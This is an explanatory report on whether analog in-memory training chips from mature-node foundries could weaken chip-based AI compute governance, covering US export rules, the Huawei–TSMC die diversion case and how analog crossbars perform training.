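# Do analog in-memory training chips made in ordinary foundries weaken chip-making controls on AI compute?

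## Why control of chip factories became a way to govern AI

Compute governance means steering artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on. A government that wants to slow AI development, or keep it from a rival, can target the chips, the data centres that house them, or the factories that make them. The United States has tightened export controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment since 2018, mainly to hold back China. Some researchers now propose similar controls to enforce a worldwide limit on the size of AI training runs.

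Most of these plans depend on the fact that only a handful of factories can make the chips that train large AI models. Analog in-memory computing might change that. An analog in-memory chip stores a model's weights, the adjustable numbers that the model learns, in an array of memory cells, and it does arithmetic with currents and voltages inside that array instead of moving data to a separate processor. Factories well behind the leading edge can make some versions of these chips. If such chips could also train large models, a government that monitored only the leading-edge factories would miss others that can make training chips.

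### Compute as a policy lever

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard statement of the case for governing AI through compute. It compares compute with the other inputs to AI, namely data, algorithms and skilled people. Anyone who has downloaded a paper or a dataset can copy it for next to nothing, and the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects, and while one company is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it.

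Sastry and colleagues break this advantage into four properties. Compute is detectable, because large training runs need big sites that use a lot of power. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can refuse to let others use it. It is quantifiable, because chips come in whole numbers and have measurable specifications. The fourth property is that a few companies dominate the supply chain, which they argue supports the other three.

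In *AI Chip Sales*, the research group Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips each big designer has sold, using earnings reports, analysts' figures and press coverage. Most of its ranges span about a factor of two. An outsider can make these estimates because five designers account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. Counting would be much harder if forty small designers bought from thirty factories.

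This matters largely because training is expensive. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable AI systems doubled about every six months and grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from spending more money on more chips. AI data centres have also continued to become more conspicuous. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

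Recent restatements of the case for governing AI through chip factories differ mainly on how long this approach will remain workable. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a regime in which states ban training above a compute threshold, move large clusters into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory onward. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs) to train but only a few to run, so restrictions have to take effect before the model exists. Barnett calls the concentrated supply chain "a governance asset" and thinks that tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding chips already sold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, accepts the same rationale but argues that the time left in which concentrated manufacturing makes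 hardware controls workable is shrinking. By an estimate Ansari cites, some of the safeguards a treaty would most need, such as meters inside the chips, would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely.

### What training computes

A neural network is a stack of layers, and most of the work in each layer is multiplying a vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix (a table of numbers). Training repeats four steps. First, in the forward pass, each layer multiplies its input $x$ by its weight matrix $W$ and passes the result on, until the network produces a prediction and a loss function measures its error. Second, in the backward pass, each layer multiplies the incoming error $\delta$ by the transposed matrix $W^{T}$ to get the error for the layer before it. Third, each layer multiplies $\delta$ by its stored input to get $\delta x^{T}$, and adds up these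 products over a batch of examples. The sum is the weight gradient $G$, which gives the direction and size of the change to every weight. Fourth, the update changes the weights by $W \leftarrow W - \eta G$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.

On a digital chip, each of the three multiplications takes about two operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a whole run takes roughly six operations per weight for every token. For a model that applies a trillion weights to each of ten trillion tokens, that is $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations. One H100 sustaining 400 trillion operations a second would take about 4,800 years, and twenty thousand of them would take about three months, which fits the lower part of Barnett's range.

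Inference (running a trained model) needs only the forward pass. An analog array for training must also perform the transposed multiplication, the gradient calculation and the weight update, or digital hardware must do some of them.

### Who makes an AI accelerator

An accelerator is a chip specialised for this arithmetic, and Nvidia designs most of them. One firm supplies about 86% of AI accelerators, and three firms hold 74% of the market for chip-design software, according to an economist's survey of concentration at each layer of the industry (Akimitsu, 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*). Google, the big exception to Nvidia's lead, designs its own accelerators, called TPUs. Epoch AI estimates that they made Google the largest holder of AI compute at the end of 2025.

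Neither company owns a chip factory. Each sends its designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips designed by other companies. For the most advanced chips, that is usually TSMC in Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. Current frontier accelerators from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon are all made on 3–5 nm processes. According to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), TSMC's rivals Intel and Samsung both brought 2 nm chips to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC.

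Leading-edge foundries need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Chinese chipmakers can partly work around the need for EUV by building up a fine pattern in several passes on older deep-ultraviolet machines, but this causes more defects and slows production (AI Frontiers, *High-Bandwidth Memory*, 2026).

A fast processor sits idle if data arrives too slowly. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips right beside the processor, supplies data faster, and every major AI chip maker, including Huawei, now uses it. AI Frontiers reports that SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States control 97% of HBM wafer production. At the start of 2026, China's leading memory maker, CXMT, was producing a generation of HBM comparable to the one South Korean companies first made in 2016.

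Advanced packaging then joins the logic and the memory into one working part. TSMC does about 90% of this packaging, according to Akimitsu, using a technique called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). A few companies buy most of the finished accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

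The scarce parts of this supply chain in 2025 were probably high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging, although people often describe leading-edge logic as the bottleneck. According to Epoch AI, the four largest AI chip designers used over 90% of the world's HBM supply and capacity for CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging, that year, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. Epoch AI also estimates that by late 2025 memory made up 63% of those designers' spending on chip components, while logic dies made up 13–14%. The controls therefore depend on several groups of factories in different countries. An analog chip that avoids TSMC's most advanced production lines escapes the chokepoints only if the system around it can also do without HBM and advanced packaging.

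### Nodes, transistors and ordinary foundries

The industry sorts chip manufacturing into generations called process nodes, each named after a length such as 28 nm or 5 nm. Smaller numbers mean newer generations. The length once matched the smallest features on the chip, but Sastry and colleagues point out that it no longer corresponds to any physical size.

The shape of the transistor is a more reliable dividing line. A transistor is a switch in which a gate controls the current through a channel of silicon. In a planar transistor, the channel lies flat and the gate sits on top. As engineers shrank this design, the gate controlled the current less well, and some leaked through switches that were supposed to be off. Engineers reduced the leakage by raising the channel into a thin fin and wrapping the gate around three sides of it. This design, the FinFET, is the most common non-planar transistor,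 and nearly all processes at 16/14 nm and below use non-planar transistors. The industry has no fixed definition of "mature node", but for the analog argument it is most useful to define it as a process at 28 nm or older with planar transistors. Planar and non-planar transistors both belong to CMOS, the standard transistor technology of nearly all digital chips, but US export rules treat them differently.

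Mature nodes need no EUV machines, and many more companies run them. A merchant foundry makes chips for any customer. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) ranks the ten largest foundries. TSMC took 72.5% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, followed by Samsung with 5.9%, China's SMIC with 5.4%, Taiwan's UMC with 3.9% and GlobalFoundries of the United States with 3.2%. The rest of the top ten are Hua Hong and Nexchip in China, VIS and PSMC in Taiwan, and Tower in Israel. Only TSMC, Samsung and SMIC make chips at 7 nm or below. The other seven depend on less advanced products such as display drivers, power-management chips and flash memory.

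These are shares of revenue, and a leading-edge wafer sells for many times the price of a mature one. The ranking therefore makes mature manufacturing look more concentrated than it is. Mature manufacturing is also less tightly controlled. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) lists mature-node technology among the parts of the supply chain that remain open to China. It also raises the possibility that Chinese firms could get around the controls by using advanced packaging to combine several mature-node chips, so digital chips from old production lines pose a similar problem to analog ones.

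### The argument and its four premises

The argument that analog chips weaken the controls runs like this:

1. The controls depend on specialised factories.
2. Analog training chips do not need those factories.
3. Such chips can do training that matters.
4. The rules do not reach them.

The conclusion that analog training chips from ordinary foundries weaken the controls depends on all four premises, and it would fail for a different reason if any one were missing.

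In the case for governing AI through its chips, the dependence on specialised factories is the easiest part to defend. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its licensing in 2020 to any firm that used US technology to make chips for Huawei. Controls on advanced chips and the equipment to make them followed in 2022, and controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2024. Governments also have methods that don't rely on controlling factories. Barnett mentions satellite imagery and analysis of power infrastructure as ways to find hidden data centres. How well these would work on an analog cluster depends much more on how much power it draws than on which factory made its chips.

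Barnett considers a new manufacturing paradigm that could produce AI chips outside the specialised factories speculative and unlikely in the near term, because new semiconductor processes have historically taken decades to mature. This is a good reason to doubt an exotic new process, but a much weaker reason to doubt a 28 nm analog chip, since foundries have run 28 nm lines for over a decade and the new part would be the circuit. Doubts about such a chip need other grounds, such as the memory cells it requires or the digital processors it needs alongside it.

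"Training that matters" is the vaguest phrase in the argument, and the hardware it requires changes over time. A chip that can only learn to recognise handwritten digits does not undermine export controls. But the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls every year, by a factor of between 3 and 60 in the estimates that Barnett collects. Hardware that can't train today's frontier models could therefore become good enough to reach the same capabilities later, even if the hardware itself doesn't improve.

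How much analog in-memory training chips weaken the rules depends in large part on whether the rules define controlled chips by what they can compute or by how a factory made them. A gap that a regulator could close by rewriting a definition would be less worrying than one that required inspectors in every mature-node factory in the world.

An argument that depends on four premises is less likely to be right than it seems. Someone who gave each premise a 70% chance, and treated them as independent, should give the conclusion about 24%. The premises aren't independent, however, and at least two of them conflict. A designer can make an analog system better at training by adding leading-edge digital processors and HBM, but each addition makes the system more dependent on TSMC and the three big memory makers.

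## How US rules decide which chips and foundries are controlled

US export rules define a controlled AI chip in two ways, which do not always cover the same chips. ECCN 3A090, an entry in the Commerce Control List, is based on what a chip can compute. A foundry often cannot check that, so since January 2025 it has also had to consider how it made the chip. If the manufacturing process is advanced enough, the foundry must treat the chip as a controlled AI chip until it has the evidence the rules require to show otherwise. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes these rules and issues the licences, also restricts chipmaking equipment, its use in advanced factories, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

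### The performance test

The most powerful AI chips fall under a part of the entry called 3A090.a. It starts from a number called total processing performance (TPP):

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

The basic step of matrix arithmetic is a multiply-accumulate operation, which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of these operations, in trillions per second. The factor of two is there because the industry counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so in practice TPP is the peak speed on a datasheet multiplied by the bit length. Chips run faster on shorter numbers, but multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels this out. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 either way. Nvidia also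 advertises speeds twice as high for matrices in which half the entries are zero, but those speeds do not count toward TPP.

A chip falls under 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 4,800. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also falls under it if its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the logic dies in the package, leaving out any die with planar transistors. (A die is a single piece of silicon, and one package can hold several.) Four Nvidia chips show how the arithmetic works:

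| Chip | Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Logic die area (mm²) | Performance density | Under 3A090.a? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Yes |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 | Yes |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | Yes |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | No |

The TPP threshold is 4% below the TPP of the A100, a chip from 2020, and the density threshold is 2% below the A100's density. The B200's TPP is more than seven times the threshold.

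The density test came later than the TPP test. The original rule of October 2022 covered only chips that also had fast links to other chips, and Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for China with slower links. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped that condition and tightened the thresholds. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) says it did so because some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". If TPP were the only test, a customer could buy four chips with a TPP of 4,000 each in place of one H100. The density test makes this expensive because the designer has to spread each chip's modest computing power over a very large area of silicon. A chip with a TPP just under 4,800 now avoids control only if its logic dies cover more than about 810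 mm², close to the maximum of about 860 mm² that a lithography machine can print in one exposure.

Nvidia did this with the H20, which has a die as large as the H100's but only 15% of its arithmetic speed. A lower tier of the entry, 3A090.b, begins at a TPP of 2,400 for a chip of the H20's density, and the H20's TPP is 2,368. The US government still imposed a licence requirement on it in April 2025, citing its memory and interconnect bandwidth. Policy has since loosened for some faster chips. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) created a way to get licences to export H200-class chips to China, with a cap on volume.

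Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if they are not designed or marketed for data centres, which exempts most gaming cards and phone processors. Two details of the entry's wording matter for analog designs. The entry refers to chips with "digital processing units", and a chip made wholly with planar transistors has no area that counts when its TPP is divided by area.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

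A foundry has difficulty applying the performance test. It receives a design file from its customer, and BIS concedes that judging a chip's performance from such a file is hard. Contracts may forbid the foundry from analysing the file. If another company does the packaging, the foundry may never see the finished product.

In October 2023 BIS gave foundries a rule of thumb that more than 50 billion transistors together with HBM was a "red flag", a warning sign they had to resolve before shipping. An A100 has about 54 billion transistors and would have raised the flag. Half an A100 would have had about 27 billion transistors, a TPP of about 2,500 and the same density as the whole chip, so it would have met the 3A090.a thresholds without raising the flag. BIS later acknowledged this weakness and a related one, that a customer could order a die just under the limit and have a packaging company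 build it into something more powerful.

A real case had already emerged in October 2024, when TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator, and found a die that TSMC had made. US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer linked to the cryptocurrency-hardware company Bitmain. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and informed the Commerce Department. Sophgo denied having any business relationship with Huawei.

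The scale of the leak is uncertain, but every published estimate is large. US officials told Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated nearly three million. Huawei's later Ascend 910C combines two such dies, so two million would be enough for a million accelerators. If a quarter of those fail in packaging, as Allen reported, about 750,000 would remain. On paper, they would have the computing power of half a million H100s or slightly more.

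The US response began in November 2024, when the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips made at 7 nm and below to Chinese customers. In January 2025 BIS added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List, which lists organisations that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The most lasting change was a new rule for every advanced foundry.

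By Allen's and Heim's figures, the largest known failure of the controls involved ordinary digital chips made on a 7 nm process at the world's most closely watched foundry. It happened because a customer misdescribed what it was buying. Analog chips are one of several ways around the controls, and so far simpler ways like this one have worked.

### The foundry presumption

BIS's January 2025 rule bases the foundry's duty on facts that are hard for a customer to fake. These are the process node, which is "immediately verifiable by the foundry", and the number of transistors in the finished package, which the foundry and the packaging company can determine together.

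The process comes first. If a logic chip comes from a 16/14 nm or more advanced process, or has non-planar transistors, the foundry must presume that it falls under 3A090.a and that its designer means it for data centres. This covers an enormous range of harmless products, from phone processors to television chips, so the rule set out three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The chip's designer is on BIS's approved list or counts as "authorised".
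- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other places under a US arms embargo, and confirms that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company on a separate approved list packages the chip and confirms the same count.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. For comparison, an H100 has 80 billion.

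The first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet, Apple, Cerebras and IBM. The list of approved packaging companies had 24, including TSMC, Samsung, Amkor and ASE. A committee from several US agencies decides who joins, considering a company's export-control record, its ownership and its ability to prevent diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China cannot join either list because, according to BIS, they could face strong pressure to give foundries false information.

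Authorised status is temporary and meant for designers that BIS has not yet vetted. It is open to companies headquartered in Taiwan or in certain countries that cooperate with the United States on export controls, as long as neither the company nor its ultimate parent is in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The designer must also agree to give the foundry information that the foundry passes on to BIS. Each quarter the foundry reports the designer's identity and which presumed or actual 3A090.a chips the designer bought, and how many. The report comes with a vetting form that covers, for example, whether the designer is a legitimate business, whether a freight forwarder is listed as the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. The first reports, covering February to April 2025, were due at the end of May 2025.

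The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) originally planned to narrow authorised status for chip designers after 13 April 2026. A week before that deadline, its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. After that, a designer keeps its status only if it has applied for approval, and for no more than 180 days after applying. A company that applies on the last day would lose its status at the end of June 2027 if BIS had not approved it by then.

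The 30-billion-transistor limit is still a rough filter. A quarter of an H100 would have about 20 billion transistors, which is under the limit. But with a TPP near 4,000 and a performance density of 19, it would fall under 3A090.a if sold for data centres. Overcoming the presumption does not make such a chip legal to ship, because the performance test still applies, but the foundry is again relying on what the customer reports.

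BIS placed the reporting duty on foundries because, it said, "only a small number" of them can make 3A090.a chips. This lets a few companies report on a much larger number of designers and packagers. The assumption that few foundries can make such chips holds for digital chips, but it would fail if a 28 nm line could make a capable training chip.

### Equipment, factories and memory

Stopping TSMC from supplying Huawei achieves little if a Chinese foundry can make the same chip, so a second group of rules is meant to keep Chinese factories behind. They require licences for the machines that advanced processes depend on, including certain tools for depositing thin films, etching patterns and inspecting wafers. In December 2024, BIS extended them to 24 more types of equipment and three kinds of software. Japan and the Netherlands, home to most of the important non-American toolmakers, have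 their own controls, and the Dutch government has never let ASML ship an EUV machine to China. The US controls on the newest technology apply worldwide. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* describes one that covers technology for gate-all-around transistors, which succeed the FinFET and have a gate that surrounds the channel on every side.

An etching tool that works at 28 nm may also be useful at 7 nm, so BIS adds an end-use control. A supplier needs a licence for almost any US-controlled item, including spare parts, if it knows that the item will help make chips at a Chinese factory that produces "advanced-node" chips. For logic, an advanced node means 16/14 nm or below, or non-planar transistors, the same boundary as in the foundry presumption. American citizens and companies also need a licence to support such a factory. The control depends on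 what each factory makes, so a Chinese factory that runs only mature nodes can still buy a great deal of US equipment.

Since December 2024, paragraph 3A090.c has controlled HBM stacks whose memory bandwidth density, the data rate divided by the stack's area, exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A stack of HBM3, the generation used in the H100, moves 819 gigabytes per second and covers about 110 square millimetres, so its density is more than 7. BIS judged at the time that every HBM stack in production exceeded the limit. Because China's memory makers lag well behind South Korea's, this control limits how many good accelerators China can build even when it has the logic dies, as Huawei did.

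### Jurisdiction over foreign factories

The foreign direct product rules extend US export law to chips made abroad, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan. A foreign-made chip can be subject to that law if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it is made in a plant whose main equipment is itself a product of such technology. Advanced foundries use American design software and machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, so nearly all their output qualifies in principle.

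Each of these rules also applies only to certain products and destinations. Under the regulation excerpted in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*, a foreign-made item comes under the advanced computing version only if it meets "both the product scope" and "the destination scope". The product scope uses ECCN 3A090, so a 28 nm microcontroller made on American machines normally stays outside this rule, while a 3A090.a accelerator from the same company's advanced line comes under it.

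Other versions of the rule depend on the customer. One has applied to Huawei's suppliers since 2020, and in October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security applied a similar rule to 13 Chinese organisations that develop advanced chips. Its December 2024 rule, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls*, extended the approach to chipmaking equipment built abroad, with exemptions for exports from Japan, the Netherlands and some other countries.

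These rules give the US government leverage over any factory that depends on American tools. BIS argues that exceeding the 3A090 thresholds without US technology is "extremely challenging". Mature foundries also mostly use American tools, so US law could probably apply to many of them if BIS widened the list of products. It would be harder to enforce against a Chinese foundry that sells only to Chinese customers, because the foundry has no exports to lose and can refuse to cooperate.

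### Chinese-owned firms abroad and the enforcement gap

Rules based only on destination let a Chinese company order through a subsidiary in another country. In October 2023 BIS required a licence for controlled chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an arms-embargoed country or Macau, wherever the company was located. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* counts 22 such countries, not including Macau.

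In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule merged this requirement, for 3A090.a chips, into a new worldwide licence requirement. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so exporters could reasonably wonder whether the older requirement still applied.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, stated that the requirement had continued to apply to Chinese-owned firms everywhere outside the United States. It did not order genuine data-centre operators to stop using chips they already had, at least "until further notice".

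How much got through in the meantime is disputed. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) describes a possible 18-month gap in which Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, and cites a Bloomberg report that Trump officials denied any gap. The dates in the guidance suggest a shorter gap of about sixteen months if counted from the January 2025 rule, or twelve if counted from the announcement that BIS would not enforce it. The officials are probably right that there was no gap in the law, but in practice a requirement that exporters have to ask about does not deter many of them.

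The foundry rule had a similar weakness. The presumption only classifies a chip, and whether that chip needs a licence depends on where it is going and who owns the customer. BIS wrote the presumption to work with the worldwide licence requirement, which it then stopped enforcing. If a company in Singapore ordered 7 nm dies and hid its Chinese parent, the law still required a licence, but a foundry that believed the company's account of its ownership no longer had a reason to apply for one. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member called on the government to enforce the Biden-era control, so that chipmakers "conduct adequate due diligence on their customers".

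Ownership also complicates the Entity List. In September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to affiliates of some listed companies, but it then suspended that rule from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). BIS has since extended the suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*. An unlisted subsidiary of a listed firm therefore remains easier to supply than its parent.

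### The tightening of November 2026

The largest change to the foundry presumption since its introduction took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), removes most of the ways a foundry could clear a chip for a designer in a risky location. It also formally rescinds the Diffusion Rule and sets new limits on renting compute to Chinese companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the advanced computing direct product rule still applies worldwide after the rescission, so foreign foundries remain within US jurisdiction. BIS is taking comments on the interim rule until 19 January 2027.

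Only approved or authorised status now helps the affected designers, because a transistor count below 30 billion no longer does, whoever packages the chip. The Korean trade press followed the change closely because Samsung and five other Korean companies are on the list of approved packagers. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) explains that the change applies to designers located in, or ultimately owned from, China, Russia and the other countries in three US risk groups, as well as Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The aim is to stop Chinese companies from setting up fronts in South-East Asia and dividing an AI chip into dies small enough to pass the count, such as the quarter-sized H100 described above.

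Within days, TSMC told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtained a US licence, according to two people familiar with the matter cited in a Reuters report (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). It also ordered closer checks on customers' parent companies, shareholders, packagers and shipping routes. Until then, TSMC had been able to review and clear some Chinese designs itself. A separate source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7 nm process before 19 November, two years after the Sophgo affair.

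The change affects many products that have nothing to do with training. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, notes that it threatens chips for smartphones, televisions and cars. No mainland Chinese company is on the approved list, so a Chinese television chip at 16 nm with a few billion transistors now generally needs a licence that it did not need in October. For Chinese designers, the test at the foundry now depends almost entirely on the manufacturing process and very little on what the chip can compute.

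That makes the lower edge of the process test more important. The Straits Times reports that TSMC's guidance generally leaves affected Chinese customers with 28 nm and 40 nm, provided their chips use no HBM or advanced packaging. The presumption itself does not cover planar chips at those nodes. The two conditions come from TSMC's own guidance, as sources described it, and another foundry with a 28 nm line might not impose them. They would not stop an analog chip by itself, but they would make it much harder to pair with fast digital hardware.

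## How an analog crossbar trains a neural network

The forward and backward products are fairly easy to compute in an analog memory array, and several laboratories have built prototype chips that compute the forward one. Changing the weights accurately is much harder. Most research on analog training is about how to do this with memory cells that respond unevenly and somewhat at random.

### Multiplying with currents

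A crossbar is a grid of horizontal wires (rows) and vertical wires (columns), with a memory cell wherever two wires cross. Each cell has a conductance, a measure of how easily current flows through it. By Ohm's law, a voltage $V$ across a cell of conductance $g$ drives a current $gV$. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into a wire add up. If row $j$ carries a voltage $V_j$, and $g_{ij}$ is the conductance of the cell that joins row $j$ to column $i$, the current out of column $i$ is

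$$I_i = \sum_j g_{ij} V_j$$

This is one entry of a matrix-vector product, and every column produces its entry at the same moment.

Conductances cannot be negative, so designers represent negative weights by adding a second array of reference cells and subtracting its current. The weight is then $W = s(g - g_{\text{ref}})$, where the scale factor $s$ converts conductance into weight.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs:

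$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.2 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose every reference cell has a conductance of 12 microsiemens (µS), and each 1 µS above or below that adds or subtracts 0.1 from the weight. The four cells then need conductances of 16, 10, 13 and 15 µS. For the input $x = (2, 1)$, the chip puts 0.2 volts on the first row and 0.1 volts on the second. The first column carries 16 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 4.2 microamps, the second carries 4.1, and a reference column carries 3.6. Subtracting the reference current leaves 0.6 and 0.5, the two entries of $Wx$.

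For the backward pass, the chip applies voltages to the columns and measures the currents in the rows. An error of $\delta = (2, -1)$ becomes 0.2 and −0.1 volts on the two columns. The rows carry 1.9 and 0.5 microamps, and a reference row carries 1.2. Subtracting the reference gives 0.7 and −0.7, which is the transposed product $W^{T}\delta$, computed in the same cells without moving any weights.

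A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) at the edge of the array turns each input number into a voltage or a timed pulse, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns each output current back into a number. Digital circuits usually compute the functions between layers, such as softmax.

The resistance and capacitance of the wires distort the pulses, which limits the size of an array. *Acceleration of Deep Neural Network Training with Resistive Cross-Point Devices* (Gokmen and Vlasov, 2016) estimated that an array of 4,096 rows by 4,096 columns was feasible. Such an array would do 16.8 million multiplications in 80 nanoseconds. Its cells would need an average conductance of about 0.04 µS, hundreds of times lower than in the example above, to avoid losing too much voltage along the wires. Designers split larger matrices across several arrays, called tiles.

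### Updating every cell at once

Computing the weight gradient requires the product $\delta x^{T}$, which takes a digital processor one multiplication per weight. Gokmen and Vlasov, then at IBM, proposed having the array compute this product and update the weights in the same operation.

Circuits at the edge of the array turn each input $x_j$ into a random train of short pulses on row $j$, and each error $\delta_i$ into one on column $i$. Larger numbers produce more frequent pulses. A single pulse has half the voltage needed to change a cell. When a row pulse and a column pulse overlap, the cell where they cross gets the full voltage, and its conductance moves by one small step. The chance of an overlap is the product of the two pulse probabilities, so the average number of steps is proportional to $\delta_i x_j$.

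In the example, $\delta x^{T}$ has the entries 4, 2, −2 and −1. If the learning rate is 0.01 and each step changes a weight by 0.01, the four weights should move four steps down, two down, two up and one up. The chip could use pulse trains with ten time slots and send pulses in 63% of the slots for an input or error of size 2. For the first weight, where both are of size 2, the pulses would overlap in about 40% of the slots, which gives four steps on average. The chip sends the upward and downward changes in separate phases with opposite voltages.

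Each update is only approximate, but in Gokmen and Vlasov's simulations, ten slots were enough for a small network to learn handwritten digits as well as it did with exact arithmetic. This required a half-voltage pulse to have less than a tenth of the effect of a full-voltage pulse. The whole update would take 20 nanoseconds, regardless of the array's size. This speed is the method's main attraction and the basis for their estimate that one chip might train a network up to 30,000 times faster than a microprocessor of the time. The estimate assumed a memory cell much better suited to training than those that existed.

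### How real cells fall short

Gokmen and Vlasov also simulated how large each fault could be before the error on handwritten digits rose from 2.0% to more than 2.3%. The size of each step could vary randomly by up to 150%, but a cell needed about 600 steps between its lowest and highest conductance, and its upward and downward steps had to match within 5%. When they pushed all the faults to their limits together, the error rose to 5.0%, so a cell that only just meets each limit is not good enough.

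An imbalance that all cells share is easy to correct, because the designer can adjust the pulse voltages for the whole array. Differences between individual cells are a bigger problem, because the chip can only correct them by addressing cells one at a time, which sacrifices the speed that made the method attractive.

*Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) lists simulator settings that researchers fitted to measurements of several kinds of cell. Resistive memory (ReRAM) changes its conductance when atoms move inside an oxide film. Phase-change memory changes its conductance when heat turns part of a material from glassy to crystalline, and electrochemical memory (ECRAM) does so when ions move into or out of a channel. In a capacitor cell, stored charge controls a transistor.

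| Cell | Nominal steps across its range | Random variation per step (% of a step) |
|---|---|---|
| Metal-oxide ECRAM | 7,089 | 200 |
| Hafnium-oxide ReRAM, exponential-step fit | 1,481 | 500 |
| Lithium ECRAM | 1,000 | 30 |
| Capacitor | 400 | 30 |
| Phase-change memory | 200 | 60 |
| ReRAM array, optimised material | 21 | 42 |
| ReRAM array, standard hafnium oxide | 4 | 22 |

A high step count is less useful if each step is very noisy. With 500% variation, 25 pulses in the same direction move a cell 25 steps on average, but the typical random error is also 25 steps (5 times the square root of 25). The ReRAM cell with 1,481 nominal steps therefore has room for only about 60 moves as large as the typical random error. This noise may also partly explain why different fits to hafnium-oxide ReRAM give such different step counts.

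Phase-change cells have some extra faults, which Nandakumar, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020), in *Mixed-Precision Deep Learning Based on Computational Memory*, measured on 10,000 cells of a prototype chip. Repeated pulses can raise the conductance gradually but cannot lower it gradually. The researchers therefore used two cells for each weight and raised one or the other, until a cell reached the top of its range and needed resetting. Their training run checked for such cells every 100 images. The conductance also drifts after each pulse, following

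$$g(t) = g(t_0)\left(\frac{t}{t_0}\right)^{-\nu}$$

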